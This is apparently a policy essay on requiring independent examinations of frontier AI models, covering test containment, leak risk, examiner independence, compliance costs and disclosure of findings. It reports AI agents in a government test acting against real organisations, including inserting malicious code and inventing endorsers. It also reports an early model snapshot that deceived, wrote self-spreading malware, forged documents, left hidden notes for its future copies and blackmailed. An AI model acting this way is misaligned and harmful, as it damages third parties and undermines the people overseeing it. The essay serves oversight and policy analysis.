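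AISI's test is the most relevant to an access law, because AISI is both an outside examiner and part of a government. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. As a trusted partner of the developers, it could also switch off their cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

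The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on the 28th. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task.

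Anthropic, too, now puts more of the blame on its models. In July it described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, it considered those incidents together with AISI's and blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour in AISI's test to be severe.

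Developers ran two of the three tests in the table themselves, so excluding outside examiners would not have prevented those. But critics of a mandate can fairly point to AISI, a well-funded and experienced examiner that still failed to control what it was testing. The models also kept more safeguards than some that examiners ask for. In Anthropic's tests they lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released products would have blocked the attacks. Nobody knows what a helpful-only version would have done in the same position.

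A law can reduce this danger by setting a containment standard for every such test, whoever runs it. The internet connection would be off unless the examiner could justify it, and someone would confirm that it was off before the test by trying to reach an outside address. A monitor would watch the run live and be able to stop it. AISI is introducing controls much like these, along with checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These controls make some tests less realistic, but they don't weaken the examiner's independence as long as the regulator sets the standard and the developer doesn't operate the monitor.

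### Governments with other aims

No government is publicly known to have used access granted for safety tests to spy, develop weapons or help a favoured company. This is less reassuring than in the other cases, because a government could keep such use secret.

SiliconANGLE reported that both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, had access to Mythos by April 2026. Nothing in the report suggests that either got access through the other. But the concern is understandable, because a test of whether Mythos can break into a power network also produces information that an intelligence agency could use to attack one.

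The US government also had other disputes with Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk after it resisted the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a jailbreak of Fable 5, which it considered minor.

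Neither episode involved misuse of an examiner's access. The Wall Street Journal traced the June order to conversations between officials and Amazon's chief executive. But a company that has refused to let the military use its model in certain ways has an obvious reason not to want the same government to have a version that doesn't refuse requests.

A requirement to state the purpose of each request, as in Article 92, helps only if someone can enforce it afterwards. A law could forbid the examiner from lending its access to military, intelligence or trade officials, and let a court inspect the access records. The ban would probably need an exception for warnings about imminent attacks. It would also make the examiner more independent by giving it legal grounds to refuse requests from other departments.

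### How much risk ten examiners add

A developer already trusts many employees with its secrets, so what matters is how much more risk the examiners bring. Suppose 3,000 insiders each have a 0.01% chance of leaking a serious secret in a given year. These figures are assumptions, chosen only to show the calculation. The chance that one person doesn't leak is 0.9999. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one of the 3,000 leaks is:

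1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If ten examiners are as trustworthy as the employees, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is about 0.1%. If each is twenty times as risky, with a yearly chance of 0.2%, the combined chance is about 2%. The overall risk rises by a little less than this, because in some years an employee would have leaked anyway.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
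|---|---|
| 3,000 insiders | 25.9% |
| 3,000 insiders and ten equally risky examiners | 26.0% |
| 3,000 insiders and ten examiners twenty times as risky | 27.4% |
| 50 insiders | 0.5% |
| 50 insiders and ten examiners twenty times as risky | 2.5% |

The last two rows are much less favorable to a mandate. If only 50 people have access to a secret, such as the full weights or an unannounced training method, adding ten risky examiners makes a leak about five times as likely. A developer that has protected its secrets well therefore has more to lose from a badly chosen examiner than a careless one does.

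The calculation also assumes that one person's leak is unrelated to another's. But ten examiners may share an office network, and a single break-in could expose all their notes. The problem grows when one firm examines several developers. Suppose a firm keeps notes on five developers, and thieves have a 1% chance each year of breaking into any given network. The chance of losing all five sets of notes in the same year is 1% if the firm keeps them on one network, and one in ten billion if it keeps them on five unconnected networks.

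A thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, will look for the person who is easiest to bribe or the laptop that is easiest to break into, and that may well be an examiner or an examiner's laptop. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 or so companies with Mythos probably had access to it, which made a leak almost inevitable. Yet the intruders got in through a contractor that evaluated models. One incident can't establish how risky examiners are, but it is a reason not to assume that they are no riskier than other people with access.

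The calculation also treats every leak as equally serious, although an examiner limited to sending questions can't give away the weights.

### Vetting

Vetting can reduce the risk of leaks, but it works best when that risk is already fairly high. Suppose a background check catches half of the people who would leak and wrongly rejects 1% of those who wouldn't. If each applicant has a 0.2% yearly risk of leaking, about two in 1,000 would leak in a year. The check would stop one of them and reject about ten honest people, and the chance that at least one of ten examiners leaks in a year would fall from about 2% to about 1%. If applicants are only as risky as the employees in the example, the same check would reject about 200 honest people for every leaker it stops, a serious loss in a field with few qualified examiners.

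Vetting reduces an examiner's independence most when the developer does it. A company that can reject any examiner as a security risk can use that power to exclude the one who found the most problems last time. International nuclear inspections have a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues note that states must consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency designates, partly to protect industrial secrets.

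The EU's procedure, which lets a developer object but makes it prove its case, is better suited to a mandate. The regulator can do the checks and invite the developer to report specific facts, such as an examiner's shares in a competitor. It should avoid excluding people by nationality alone, because an order like the American one of June 2026 would keep almost all European examiners, however trustworthy, away from the model.

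### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars an examiner from certain jobs for a time after the examination. Charnock and colleagues cite two American rules. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised, and senior auditors must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client.

Both rules stop people from joining the company they examined, so that the hope of a job there doesn't make them lenient. Such rules address the conflict of interest in the KPMG case. AI developers are asking for protection against examiners who leave to work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, examiners could pose less of this risk than a developer's own staff. That is plausible, since California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids most contracts that stop employees from joining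 a rival.

A ban on both kinds of move would shut an examiner out of most well-paid jobs in the field for a year. Some of the best candidates would refuse the work, and those who accepted would expect compensation. The regulator should pay it, because an examiner paid by the developer would depend on the developer for a year's income. The regulator could also match the length of the ban to what the examiner saw. For someone who only sent questions to Larch Release through an interface, there is little or no need for a ban on joining a competitor, while someone who spent months among the developer's engineers might need to wait the full year.

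### Bans on serving two developers at once

According to Reuters, another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, because a person who spends Monday at Anthropic and Tuesday at OpenAI may unintentionally use what they learned at one while working at the other.

If the ban applied to whole organisations, it could leave too few examiners. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. That summer, METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, at OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack. METR then signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, initially for eight weeks, according to Anthropic. AISI also planned to use METR for an independent review. Under an organisation-wide ban, METR would have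 had to do this work one developer at a time.

Exclusivity also makes an examiner more dependent on its client, because offending that client could end all its income. A firm with four clients could lose one and keep operating. It could also check each developer's monitoring for weaknesses it had found in another's. Instead of requiring exclusivity, a law could require a separate team for each developer, with its own files and network, and ban individuals from serving two developers at once. Separate networks would also reduce the chance that a single break-in exposes every developer.

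### Observers

Developers have also proposed that their employees watch embedded teams work. Other industries accept some supervision. Charnock and colleagues note that American nuclear plants must escort visitors in protected areas, and that a state may send representatives to accompany international nuclear inspectors.

An observer can stop an examiner from wandering into an unrelated project or photographing a screen, but an observer who sits in on interviews will make employees less frank. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell examiners informally about concerns they haven't raised with management. Few would do so in front of a colleague who reports to management. An observer who sees the test questions also creates the same problem as a full log.

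The observer can have a much narrower role than the developers seem to want. A member of the security staff could escort examiners in the building and check what they take out, but stay out of interviews and away from the examiners' screens. For the most sensitive work, such as tests of a helpful-only model, a second examiner from a different organisation could be present throughout. Two people would then have to cooperate to misuse the model, and neither would work for the developer.

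### Liability and penalties

Penalties for deliberate theft are the easiest to justify, and they place no burden on honest examiners. They should also apply to a company that receives the secrets. KPMG used the plans that inspectors gave it, so punishing only the inspectors would have left the firm free to recruit another. An AI law could fine a developer for obtaining confidential test plans or a rival's training methods.

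Careless mistakes are harder to deal with. If a model under test breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital shouldn't have to wait for a developer, an examiner and a contractor to settle who was at fault. One solution is to make whoever controls the test environment compensate the victim first, and then let them recover a share from anyone else at fault. Under this rule, AISI would have paid for any damage from its July test, while Anthropic might have paid first and then recovered part of the money from Irregular.

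Unlimited liability would drive away non-profits and university groups, and leave the work to large firms that can buy insurance. Those firms often have other business with developers. A cap on liability for honest mistakes, with compulsory insurance up to that amount and public money beyond it, would allow smaller examiners to continue. The law should also protect examiners from lawsuits over unfavourable findings reached in good faith. Otherwise a developer could influence the result by threatening to sue.

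### Auditors who compete for clients

These rules all rely on the examiner wanting to find problems. Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that auditors who compete for developers' business will not want to. He is criticising a proposal by Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, under which the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that volunteered would get some protection from liability and could choose their own licensed auditor.

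Scholl compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, a bank could go to a more compliant one. An agency that refused would have lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened its survival. He expects AI auditors to apply the minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as they can, because doing more would lose them clients. The developers' customers may not object, since some would take light oversight as a sign that a developer was focusing on features.

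Supporters of licensed auditors reply that the government can withdraw the licence of any auditor that fails to uphold the standards. According to Scholl, Freedman also argues that independent checks would keep the facts separate from political decisions. A similar scheme by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic would also let the private regulators penalise developers.

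The threat of losing a licence deters auditors only if the government discovers bad audits soon enough. Suppose it repeats one audit in ten, chosen at random, and always recognises a bad one. An auditor that wrongly passes five models then has a 41% chance of being caught at least once. That risk would deter an auditor if it stood to lose its licence, but not if the penalty were small. Scholl mentions that accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined just $745,000. Governments have also hesitated to close large accounting firms because so few would remain, and AI auditing has even fewer firms.

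Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Scholl accepts this but thinks random assignment would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve auditors' methods. The regulator could keep auditors competing by planting known faults in test copies of a model and assigning more work to the auditors that find them.

An experiment in another industry gives some support for this. Esther Duflo and her co-authors studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. In a randomised trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring an AI model's dangerous abilities, so rechecking would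 be less reliable for AI.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries such as aviation and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and failures could badly harm outsiders. The study describes how these systems are organised, not how well they work. On this basis, it recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could handle governance, security and black-box tests under public supervision, with firms appointed from a pool according to their expertise.

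How far Scholl's argument applies to a mandate depends on who appoints the examiner. Under Illinois's SB 315, a large developer hires its own auditor, who therefore has a commercial reason to be lenient. Voluntary embedded assessments have the same weakness. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

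Under Article 92, the European Commission appoints the experts, so a developer can't replace a strict one with a lenient one. An expert may still hope for private work from the developer later, so the Commission should ask about future contracts as well as past ones. The Commission could also have its own staff do more of the testing, but Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU might need hundreds of staff.

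## Estimating what compliance costs

Someone has to pay the examiners, no matter who appoints them, and the developer has to provide engineers, computers and perhaps a locked room. Developers object that this costs too much and that small companies couldn't afford it. Whether they are right depends on the company's revenue, how long the examination lasts and, above all, whether it delays a release.

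### Adding up the cost

The cost of one examination is:

total cost = (examiner-months × monthly fee) + (staff-months × monthly staff cost) + computing + facilities + legal work + delay

An examiner-month is one examiner working full time for a month, and a staff-month is the same for one of the developer's employees. Computing means running the model for the tests. Facilities include secure rooms, company laptops and background checks. Legal work covers the contract, the confidentiality terms and the review of the draft report. The cost of delay is:

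delay = annual revenue × share of revenue that depends on the release × days lost ÷ 365

The formula includes every cost, no matter who pays. A regulator that appoints its own experts could pay them with public money, but the developer would still have to spend staff time and face the delay.

Staff time is easy to underestimate because an examination needs help from several departments. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues note that engineering, security, legal and management staff may all have work to do for as long as the examiners stay, though much of it resembles the routine work of taking on a new employee. But they warn in an earlier paper on model access that a developer may have few people who know how to set up the safeguards, and that those people may have no time. In that case, a month of an engineer's salary understates the cost, because the developer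 also loses the engineer's other work.

### How long examinations have taken

The best public records come from embedded assessments.

| Examination | Examiners | Duration | Examiner-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | 3 | Six days on site | About 4 |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, reported in October 2026 | 2 | Three weeks | 6 |
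| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | 6 | Four months (planned) | About 104 |

Charnock and colleagues describe METR's work at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and METR reported a similar test of OpenAI's agent monitoring in October.

The investigation into the attack on Hugging Face was meant to take two days but took six. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to run more experiments and clear up questions about how it had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August because their second report had noted that the data were incomplete. Such overruns are likely to recur, since examiners often can't tell what is missing until they have worked through what they were given. The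 six days exclude any work between visits, and the final report appeared four weeks after the first visit began.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that a team of six would work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that comes to 24 examiner-months, about 35 times the effort of METR's pilot at Anthropic. This is a plan, so nobody knows yet how long the work will actually take.

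Another research organisation, Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving its outside assessors such different amounts of time and access. The variation is useful for estimating cost because it shows that an examination can take three weeks of one person's work or two years of it.

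Future assessments could be larger still. Charnock and colleagues want them to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Six examiners working all year would put in 72 examiner-months, three times as many as Apollo plans.

### Fees and computing

METR charged OpenAI nothing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model. METR still has to pay its examiners with money from elsewhere. Lawmakers who required dozens of examinations a year couldn't count on anyone to do them for free.

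The investigation at OpenAI also used a surprising amount of computing. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they spent about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. If an examiner costs $30,000 a month, and all three examiners worked full time for the four weeks between the first visit and publication, their time cost about $83,000, roughly a fifth of the value of the credits.

They needed so much computing because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and gave much of the work to AI agents. Using agents saved time but made the results less reliable. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An examiner who relies on AI agents should therefore budget for people to check the agents' work.

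If the $400,000 reflects what a customer would have paid rather than what OpenAI spent to run the models, it probably overstates what OpenAI gave up. But an examiner who had to buy the same computing at market prices would need the full amount. OpenAI is also supplying computing for Apollo's tests, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

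### Estimates from industry and government

*Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes an early dispute about audit prices. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told the agency that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing a system, and small compared with the technology's impact. Both could be right, since a $300,000 audit would be 0.3% of a $100 million development budget but 30% of a $1 million one.

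Another respondent, Protofect, said that prices vary widely with the size of the company, the complexity of its data and how important AI is to the product. Hugging Face said the cost comes from technical, legal and social expertise, creating and labelling data, and computing. NTIA concluded that the costs were manageable. These submissions concerned AI audits in general and are now old, so they are weak evidence of what it costs to examine a frontier model.

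The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it. The Commission made these estimates before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models, so they don't cover an examination under Article 92, and multiplying them by the number of frontier models would give a small but meaningless total.

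### A worked example

The table shows the estimated cost of complying with a hypothetical law that requires an examination on the scale of Apollo's pilot. The examiner-months come from that pilot, and the computing cost comes from METR's estimate. The other figures are assumptions, including one staff-month for every two examiner-months.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 24 months at $30,000 | $720,000 |
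| Developer's staff | 12 months at $60,000 | $720,000 |
| **Labour** | | **$1.44 million** |
| Computing | As in the Hugging Face investigation | $400,000 |
| Secure room, devices and vetting | One room for four months | $100,000 |
| Legal work | Contract and review of the report | $150,000 |
| **Total before delay** | | **$2.09 million** |
| Delay | Ten days, affecting a fifth of $500 million in revenue | $2.74 million |
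| **Total** | | **$4.83 million** |

Compliance labour alone costs 0.3% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 29% for one that earns $5 million. Adding computing, facilities and legal work raises the shares to 0.4% and 42%. The larger company could pay this without much trouble, but the smaller one might have to lay off some of the people who build its model.

The delay costs the larger company more than all other compliance costs combined. But for the smaller company, a ten-day delay that affects a fifth of its revenue costs only about $27,000. The cost of delay grows with revenue but the examiners' fee doesn't, so the two companies have different reasons to object and would benefit from different remedies.

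### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the company with $500 million in revenue, whose base total is $4.8 million. The ranges are again assumptions.

| Assumption | Low, base and high values | Total at low value | Total at high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner-months | 3, 24, 48 | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Staff-months | 3, 12, 36 | $4.3 million | $6.3 million |
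| Computing | $50,000, $400,000, $2 million | $4.5 million | $6.4 million |
| Facilities and legal work | $100,000, $250,000, $500,000 | $4.7 million | $5.1 million |
| Days of delay | 0, 10, 30 | $2.1 million | $10.3 million |
| Share of revenue affected | 5%, 20%, 100% | $2.8 million | $15.8 million |

The share of revenue that depends on the release matters most and is hard to estimate. Most customers can keep using the previous model for ten days, so a developer that claims its whole revenue is at stake is almost certainly exaggerating. Some sales will also be delayed rather than lost. The company also saves the cost of running the new model during the delay, so it loses less profit than revenue. If running costs are half of revenue, the delay in the example costs about $1.4 million, slightly less than the labour.

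The true cost could also be higher than the formula's estimate. If a new model will lead the market for only 100 days before a rival overtakes it, a ten-day delay uses up a tenth of that lead, and customers who leave in the meantime may not come back. This is less of a problem if the same law applies to the rival, but the rival may be below the law's threshold or sell only in countries without such a law.

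For the company with $5 million in revenue, the number of examiner-months matters far more than the delay. An examination like METR's at Anthropic, with one person for three weeks, would require about $21,000 of examiner time and, at the same ratio as before, another $21,000 of staff time. The total would be 0.8% of the company's revenue instead of 29%.

### Avoiding delay

An examination delays a release only by the time it adds to the work the developer would have done anyway. Suppose the developer of Larch spends 21 days on its own tests after training Larch Release. The EU Code of Practice's usual minimum of 20 business days is 28 calendar days. If the examiners start on the same day as the developer's own testers, the examination adds seven days. If they can't start until the developer has finished, it adds 28. If the developer's revenue is $500 million a year and the delay affects a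 fifth of it, the cost is about $1.9 million in the first case and $7.7 million in the second.

The examiners could also start during training. Charnock and colleagues argue that tests of intermediate checkpoints can run alongside training and so needn't delay the release. They suggest that in the first pilots, the examiners supply the tests and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints. By the time Larch Release exists, the examiners would have set up their tools, learned how the developer stores its records and dealt with most of the false alarms.

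Some of the work has to wait for the finished model. An examiner who found that Larch Midpoint couldn't break into a test network would need to repeat the test on Release, but repeating a prepared test is much quicker than designing one. If the examiners need only 14 more days with Release, they finish before the developer does, and the examination causes no delay. This works only if the law counts time spent on earlier checkpoints towards any minimum period.

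Developers delay releases for safety reasons without any mandate. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants OpenAI's non-profit parent to keep control of the company, quotes Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models, and that its requests for more data had delayed releases at other times. An estimate of a mandate's cost should therefore exclude any delay that the developer's own committee would have caused anyway.

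A thorough examination may also prevent a longer delay. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" after the Hugging Face attack. If a similar incident forced a company with $20 billion in annual revenue to withhold a model for two weeks, and this affected a fifth of its revenue, the company would lose about $153 million. An examination that cost $2.09 million would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such an incident by 1.4 percentage points.

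For the company with $500 million in revenue, the same two weeks would cost $3.8 million, so the examination would have to reduce the chance by 54 percentage points. Few examinations could do that, so a company of this size would usually lose money on one, even if it spared other people far greater harm. The developer's accounts don't include the losses of a cyberattack's victims, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the developer. Supporters of a mandate also shouldn't promise every developer that it will save money.

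### What happened with Sarbanes-Oxley

Official estimates of a new audit rule's cost can be far too low. The best-known example is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the managers of public companies to assess the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to report on that assessment.

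In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that the managers' part would cost each company an average of about $91,000 a year. After the first companies had complied, Financial Executives International, an association of senior finance staff, surveyed 217 of them and reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, about 48 times the SEC's estimate.

This comparison is unfair, though critics of regulation like it. The SEC left out the outside auditor's fee, which made up about $1.3 million of the average in the survey. It also averaged over all public companies, including very small ones, while the companies in the survey had average revenue of about $5 billion. The association's members had to do the work, so they had no reason to report a low figure. Without the auditor's fee, the survey's average is still about 34 times the SEC's figure. Company size must explain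 part of that gap, but we can't tell how much from these two averages.

The companies' own forecasts are better evidence. In mid-2004, a few months before most of them had to comply, the association's members expected to spend $3.14 million on average. They knew their own accounts and had already started the work, but the actual figure was 39% higher.

Costs later fell. Companies had to document their controls from scratch only once, and in 2007 regulators told auditors to concentrate on the controls most likely to let a serious error through. In an SEC survey published in 2009, companies subject to the outside audit reported that their average cost had fallen 19%, from $2.87 million before the 2007 changes to $2.33 million afterwards. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the outside audit.

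If the AI example were wrong by as much as the companies' own forecasts, the cost would rise from $2.09 million to $2.9 million, still only 0.6% of the larger company's revenue. A tenfold error would bring it to about $21 million, or 4% of revenue, which the company would notice. Staff time is the most likely source of such an error, because public accounts of AI examinations give the number of visitors and the length of their stay but little about the hours their hosts spent helping them.

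A law could limit the damage from a bad estimate by requiring developers and examiners to record the hours and computing they use for examinations during the first year. The regulator would then publish the totals and soon reconsider the scope of the examinations. Under Section 404, the main reform of the auditors' work came about three years after the first companies complied.

### Small developers

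A fixed cost helps large companies compete against small ones, so a law meant to restrain the biggest developers could end up protecting them. If an examination costs every developer $2.09 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of that revenue, while its smallest rivals may have to close or sell themselves to a larger company.

The usual reply to the cost objection is to exempt companies below a revenue threshold. The audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 starts on 1 January 2028 and applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). For a company just above that threshold, the labour in the example would cost 0.3% of revenue. This probably overstates the burden, because a compliance audit need not involve months of work on the model. Compliance would still be affordable with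 a much lower threshold, since the same labour would cost 1% of revenue for a company with $144 million in annual revenue.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A well-funded start-up with no customers could train a model as capable as Larch and stay below any revenue threshold. A threshold based on computing power would cover the start-up, but the start-up would then have to pay the full cost of compliance. A law could use computing power to decide which developers it covers and revenue to decide how much each one pays.

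Public funding can cover part of the rest. If the government paid the examiners in the example, the company with $5 million in revenue would save $720,000, but it would still have to provide staff time worth another $720,000, or 14% of its revenue. To make the examination affordable for a small company, the regulator would also have to shorten it or pay for some of the staff time.

Developers, rather than taxpayers, could pay for the examiners. A regulator that ordered ten examinations a year and paid examiners $720,000 for each would need $7.2 million a year. If it charged developers in proportion to their revenue, and their combined revenue was $100 billion, the company with $500 million in revenue would pay $36,000 and the company with $5 million would pay $360. Because every developer would pay whether or not the regulator examined it that year, the examiners' income wouldn't depend on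 pleasing any one of them.

Cheaper methods would help small companies most. The suggestions NTIA collected include shared standards, so that developers don't each pay to invent their own, and technical tools that let an auditor ask specific questions without receiving all the underlying data. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asked the government to fund the development of such tools. Charnock and colleagues also suggest using standard contracts and having one employee coordinate the whole examination. These measures make an examination cheaper to set up but save little on the testing itself.

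Small developers may also have to wait longer. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to fall more heavily on examiners than on developers, because few organisations can do this work and those that can would have to take staff away from other tests and research. If a law forbids a release until an examiner has finished, and the large developers have booked every examiner for six months, a start-up's release is delayed by six months. For a company with $5 million in annual revenue, a six-month delay to all of that revenue costs $2.5 million, which is more than the examination costs. Some start-ups would run out of money first. The law should set a date by which the examination must begin, and let the developer release the model if the regulator can't find an examiner in time. This is a real concession on safety, but the regulator could limit it by sending examiners to the most capable models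 first.

### The same examination in several places

Developers also complain that they will have to pay for similar examinations in each state and country. *AI Audits*, a 2025 research memo, explains how this would raise costs. States may define a frontier developer differently, demand different disclosures and set different deadlines for reporting incidents. A company then needs a separate process for each state and has to present the same evidence several times. Insurers may base premiums on the strictest regime, which would raise costs even where the rules are mild.

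The memo replies that a developer could prepare one set of documents for all of them, based on the report that the EU's Code of Practice already asks for. The developer would add whatever a particular state requires and run one audit a year, timed to meet the earliest deadline. To test this, the memo compares the Code with bills proposed in Illinois and Michigan, and finds that their requirements largely overlap. It doesn't measure the savings, and Illinois has since passed a different bill, SB 315. But the memo's approach seems sensible for documents, which cost little to copy.

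American states also impose a smaller burden than they might have. *AI Audits* reports that in September 2025 California removed from SB 53 a yearly audit that would have begun in 2030, and that New York's legislators took an audit requirement out of the RAISE Act. The memo suggests that the sponsors of such bills gave up audits to make them easier to pass. Developers in those states avoid the cost of a mandatory audit, but the public has to rely more on what developers report about themselves.

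Sharing an examination of the model itself could save much more than sharing documents. If three jurisdictions each required the examination in the example and ran it separately, the labour would cost $4.32 million. If two of the regulators instead accepted the first one's results, which is called mutual recognition, and each ordered extra tests costing a fifth of the original, the total would be $2.02 million. The regulators would have to agree on the version of the model, the depth of access and the independence of the examiners, or the strictest of them would have good reason to refuse.

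A second examination can be worthwhile. If two examiners each have an independent 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that both miss it is 9%. Under mutual recognition, every regulator would accept the first examiner's results, including any mistakes. Recognition therefore suits work that should give the same result whoever does it, such as checking hashes, security arrangements and company records. A regulator that suspects the first examiner missed something should be able to order a new test of that point. It should also pay for the test, which would discourage it from repeating work without a good reason.

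## Deciding who sees the findings

Regulators that accept each other's examinations have to share the findings, and every new reader makes a leak more likely. Developers fear leaks because a finding can expose a trade secret, give attackers useful detail, mislead people about the product they use, or embarrass the developer with something true. Only trade secrets and details useful to attackers justify withholding information from the public, and even then the examiner can usually publish the conclusion.

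### Which harms justify secrecy

Suppose an examiner learns how Larch's developer grades the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, and that this method halves the cost of training. If the examiner published the method, rivals could copy it and the developer would permanently lose its lead. That is a good reason to withhold the method, but not to withhold its effect on the model, such as teaching it to cheat. In practice the two can be hard to separate. A person familiar with the developers' past dealings told Reuters that information the developers consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

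Details that help attackers usually need to stay secret only temporarily. A prompt that gets Larch Release to explain how to break into a server is useful to criminals only until the developer blocks it. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. A few details, such as working instructions for a biological weapon written by Larch Helpful, would never become safe to publish because no later change to the model would make them harmless.

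In August, after tests by two outside partners had gone beyond their intended boundaries, OpenAI (2026) raised the concern that findings could mislead the public, pointing out that tests with deliberately lowered safeguards don't show how a model ordinarily behaves in public use. This is a fair complaint, but the remedy is to publish more. The examiner can name the version, list the safeguards that were off, and print the released product's result next to the raw model's. UK AISI names the versions in its account of tests for research sabotage, distinguishing pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 from the other models it tested.

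Developers should not be able to keep a finding secret because it is embarrassing, since the purpose of an examination is to find faults. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts this in principle. According to Charnock and colleagues, he would let a developer redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. However, "commercially sensitive" could cover almost anything that puts customers off. A law could limit this ground to information that would help a competitor build its own model. A developer could then use it to redact Larch's grading method, but not the finding that Larch cheats.

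### An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 shows how a finding about one snapshot of a model can be reported as news about another. In 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of the model. Apollo found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malicious code, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot inside or outside the company. Anthropic published this advice that May in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

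Customers never received that snapshot. Anthropic said that the snapshot followed harmful instructions much too readily and that the company had largely corrected this before release.

Readers of the news coverage could easily miss the distinction. TechCrunch included the words "early version" in its headline. Axios explained in its article that Apollo had tested an early version, but wrote in its headline that Anthropic's "new AI model" showed an ability to deceive and blackmail. The headline had some basis, because the blackmail came from Anthropic's own tests. But someone who read only the headline couldn't have known that Apollo's warning concerned an unreleased version.

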